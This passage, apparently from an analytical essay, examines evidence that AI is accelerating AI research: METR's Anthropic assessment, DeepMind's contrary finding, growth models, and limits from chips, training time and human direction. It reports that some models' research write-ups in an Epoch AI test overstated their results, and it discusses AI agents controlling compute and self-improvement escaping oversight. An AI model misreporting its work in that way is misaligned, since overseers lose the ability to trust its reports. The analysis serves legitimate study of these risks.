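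The reverse may be happening in 2026, because two broad indices of capability don't show the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem. Someone who used loss as A in the growth equation would find a sevenfold acceleration that doesn't appear in either index.

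The measurement may also be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code was small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, the units they predict, and may not have corrected for it. The change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. But if the new tokens were longer and harder to predict, it would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the contrast with later progress look sharper than it was.

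### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

More direct evidence of AI's contribution comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal records of computing, staffing and test results. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

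Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later gain, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no change in the trend. He argues that including the unreleased internal models rules this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump and a change of slope, and found that it fitted quite well with progress 1.63 times as fast as before Mythos. The distinction matters because a one-off jump, perhaps from training a larger model, is not evidence of feedback.

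METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in a pace of 1.9 times the old one, and without AI progress would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace. Outsiders can't check this guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

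### How much extra labour a doubling takes

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Progress in capability comes partly from training with more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power is still growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

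Labour is only one of the two inputs to better algorithms. Under the square-root rule, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour at first. Keeping up that pace takes even more, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Suppose, for example, that β is 0.83 and that software efficiency used to double every year while labour and computing for experiments grew in step. At twice the pace, efficiency quadruples every year. If computing and the number of human researchers keep growing at their old rates, the factor by which AI multiplies their labour has to grow about 3.2-fold a year to hold the new pace. A fourfold boost to labour would double the pace at the start, but maintaining it a year later would take nearly a thirteenfold boost.

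Cotra's own rough estimate of the present boost is tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. These figures agree well, but people's reports of their own productivity are weak evidence. A tenfold boost is also a demanding claim, because it requires that any necessary tasks people still do at their old speed took up at most a tenth of their working time before AI arrived.

The amount of code that AI produces doesn't settle how much more productive it makes researchers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and in July 2026 Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued this implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A reader replied with a case in which the boost would be smaller. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that every piece of code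 needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, they could finish at most twice as much. An eightfold increase in code must therefore include a lot of code that needs less other work, such as quick trials of ideas nobody would have bothered to test before. Some of those trials will produce useful results, but probably fewer per line of code than before.

### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

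Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

A few weeks later, in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster launches. He means that AI helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which the safety report also described. His claim and the October finding can both be true if AI speeds up many steps while the slowest steps still set the pace. More frequent launches don't imply faster progress, since a company can release the same yearly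 improvement in four steps instead of two. The October finding came from a formal risk assessment, so it should count for more than a remark in an interview, at least until the company publishes a newer assessment.

### Can a model invent a training method?

One can test whether AI can do the parts of research that people still do, instead of measuring a company's overall pace. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a recent human invention that the models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked AI agents to find their own method that worked as well, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

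GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results provide little evidence about their ability to invent methods.

The comparison is harsh in that Epoch AI took as its standard a human method that had succeeded, and many human projects lead nowhere. Another human team with the same budget might have fallen well short of it too. A single technique is also a small sample. But the exaggerated write-ups are a problem regardless, because a laboratory that can't trust its agents' reports needs people to check them.

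Owen and Bye accept that AI can already do software engineering for AI research and can keep improving results on a defined metric, but they see an obvious gap in its ability to carry out a whole research project. Models also fall short in everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on the organisation's own work tasks.

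None of this rules out a doubling at Anthropic, where people can choose the questions and leave the engineering to AI. It does make a tenfold boost to labour harder to believe, unless choosing questions and judging answers had taken up very little of researchers' time. Faster engineering may partly replace good judgement, because a team that can test 20 ideas in a day has less need to know in advance which one will work. Research would then depend less on labour and more on computing power, since every test needs chips.

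### Resources, easier discoveries or a better optimiser

In the growth equation, proportional progress equals P/A^β, so it can speed up because the company adds chips and people, because good improvements become easier to find, or because AI makes research more effective. Only the last of these is feedback from the product to the optimiser.

Records of inputs can be used to test whether greater resources explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which saw Anthropic's records, is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capability (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan added that most of the Claude models released that year, including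 some of the most advanced, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

Kaplan nevertheless calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the rest of his account, because a company may need many experiments to discover how to train its final model with little computing. The size of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to P. Cotra's calculation also changes if algorithms supply most of the progress. If their share is three quarters, algorithms would have to improve only 2.3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double, and the initial boost to labour would be about 5.4-fold.

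The possibility that discoveries became easier is harder to rule out. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration in three of its four measures of capability, at about the time companies began training models to reason at length. Several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing per answer. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. AI did little research of its own in 2024, so the acceleration looks like the work of much the same kind of optimiser, searching where improvements were easier to find. Something similar could have happened in 2026.

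If progress has sped up because discoveries have become easier, every company should benefit fairly soon, because researchers change jobs and copy what works. If a company's internal AI is the cause, progress should speed up most where that AI is best and most widely used, with a delay while people learn to use each new model. METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 with all developers included, together with Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration, are weak evidence that internal AI is the cause. But the gap between METR's two figures may come from how each company's models perform on benchmarks, and Google DeepMind's finding comes from its own assessment, not METR's.

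*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: how much research labour a more capable model supplies, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much capability the effort produces. The first two together determine λ. For example, if a 1 per cent gain in capability brings 2 per cent more labour, and 1 per cent more labour brings 0.5 per cent more effort, λ is 1. The third link determines β, because it shows how much effort each further gain takes.

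Because of METR's findings, Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had thought and the second somewhat stronger. Some economists hold that labour and computing work only in fixed proportions, so extra labour is worthless without extra chips. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules this out, because labour sped up and growth in computing did not. Chips could still become the limit later, and some algorithms may be useful only at scales that nobody can yet afford to test. He also considers the last link a little stronger, since reinforcement learning made some of the recent progress easier.

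The links also constrain one another. Someone who doubts that AI has added much labour but accepts that progress has doubled must conclude that discoveries became easier. Added AI labour would make an explosion more likely through a higher λ, and easier discoveries would do so through a lower β. The gain from easier discoveries may not last as long, because a rich area of research can be exhausted within a few years, whereas a better optimiser remains useful in later areas.

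To separate λ from β, a company would have to give comparable teams the same chips and problems, and let only some of them use its newest model. METR's reasons for crediting AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration might include such evidence, but Anthropic redacted them.

### Chips, training runs and human direction

Three parts of the loop are still largely outside the AI's control. The first is hardware. A better model adds research labour immediately, but adding chips takes longer because it depends on factories and power supplies. AI helps to design chips, as AlphaEvolve does at Google, but the benefit comes only with the next generation of hardware.

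Training time is the second limit on how quickly AI research can speed up. According to outside estimates quoted by gw, the largest training runs take three to four months, and two of OpenAI's recent models came five to six months apart. Ord notes that such steps may take months or even years. At five months a round, a year allows about 2.4 rounds, so each round would have to multiply the speed of research by about 2.6 for it to go from twice to 20 times its old speed in that year. Changes to tools and instructions can take much less time, but no company has shown that they are enough to keep progress accelerating between training runs.

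The third is human direction, the least fixed of the three. People still choose the goals, judge the results and decide what to train, but they are giving some of this up. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next versions of Gemini.

People could also slow the loop on purpose. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding self-improvement without human oversight, but points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries companies held back on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better training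 methods. In the growth equation, such a limit would hold down one measure of A while P kept rising.

AI research has little in common with natural selection. The people and models that propose changes understand much of what they are changing, and a research group can combine ideas from many sources in an afternoon. One resemblance is that improvement happens in generations, because a model's weights usually stay frozen while it helps to build its successor.

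Human science is a closer match for AI research. Kremer's population loop works in nearly the same way as L = C·A, except that in AI research the extra thinkers arrive as soon as the software improves. AI systems doing research also inherit code and papers, as human scientists do, and depend on experiments that more thinking can't speed up. But human science has never had a way to replace its thinkers with better ones every few months. Ord's equation covers only the growing number of copies, so it leaves out this replacement.

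The case of a better thinker working with much the same equipment could also help to decide between Yudkowsky and Hanson on whether the human brain was what held science back. If the informal reports from Anthropic are right, about 12 times as much labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress. That would mean the thinker matters but was not the only limit, since progress would otherwise have sped up by more. Cotra's tenfold figure can't confirm this, because she derived it from the doubling by assuming that labour and computing matter equally.
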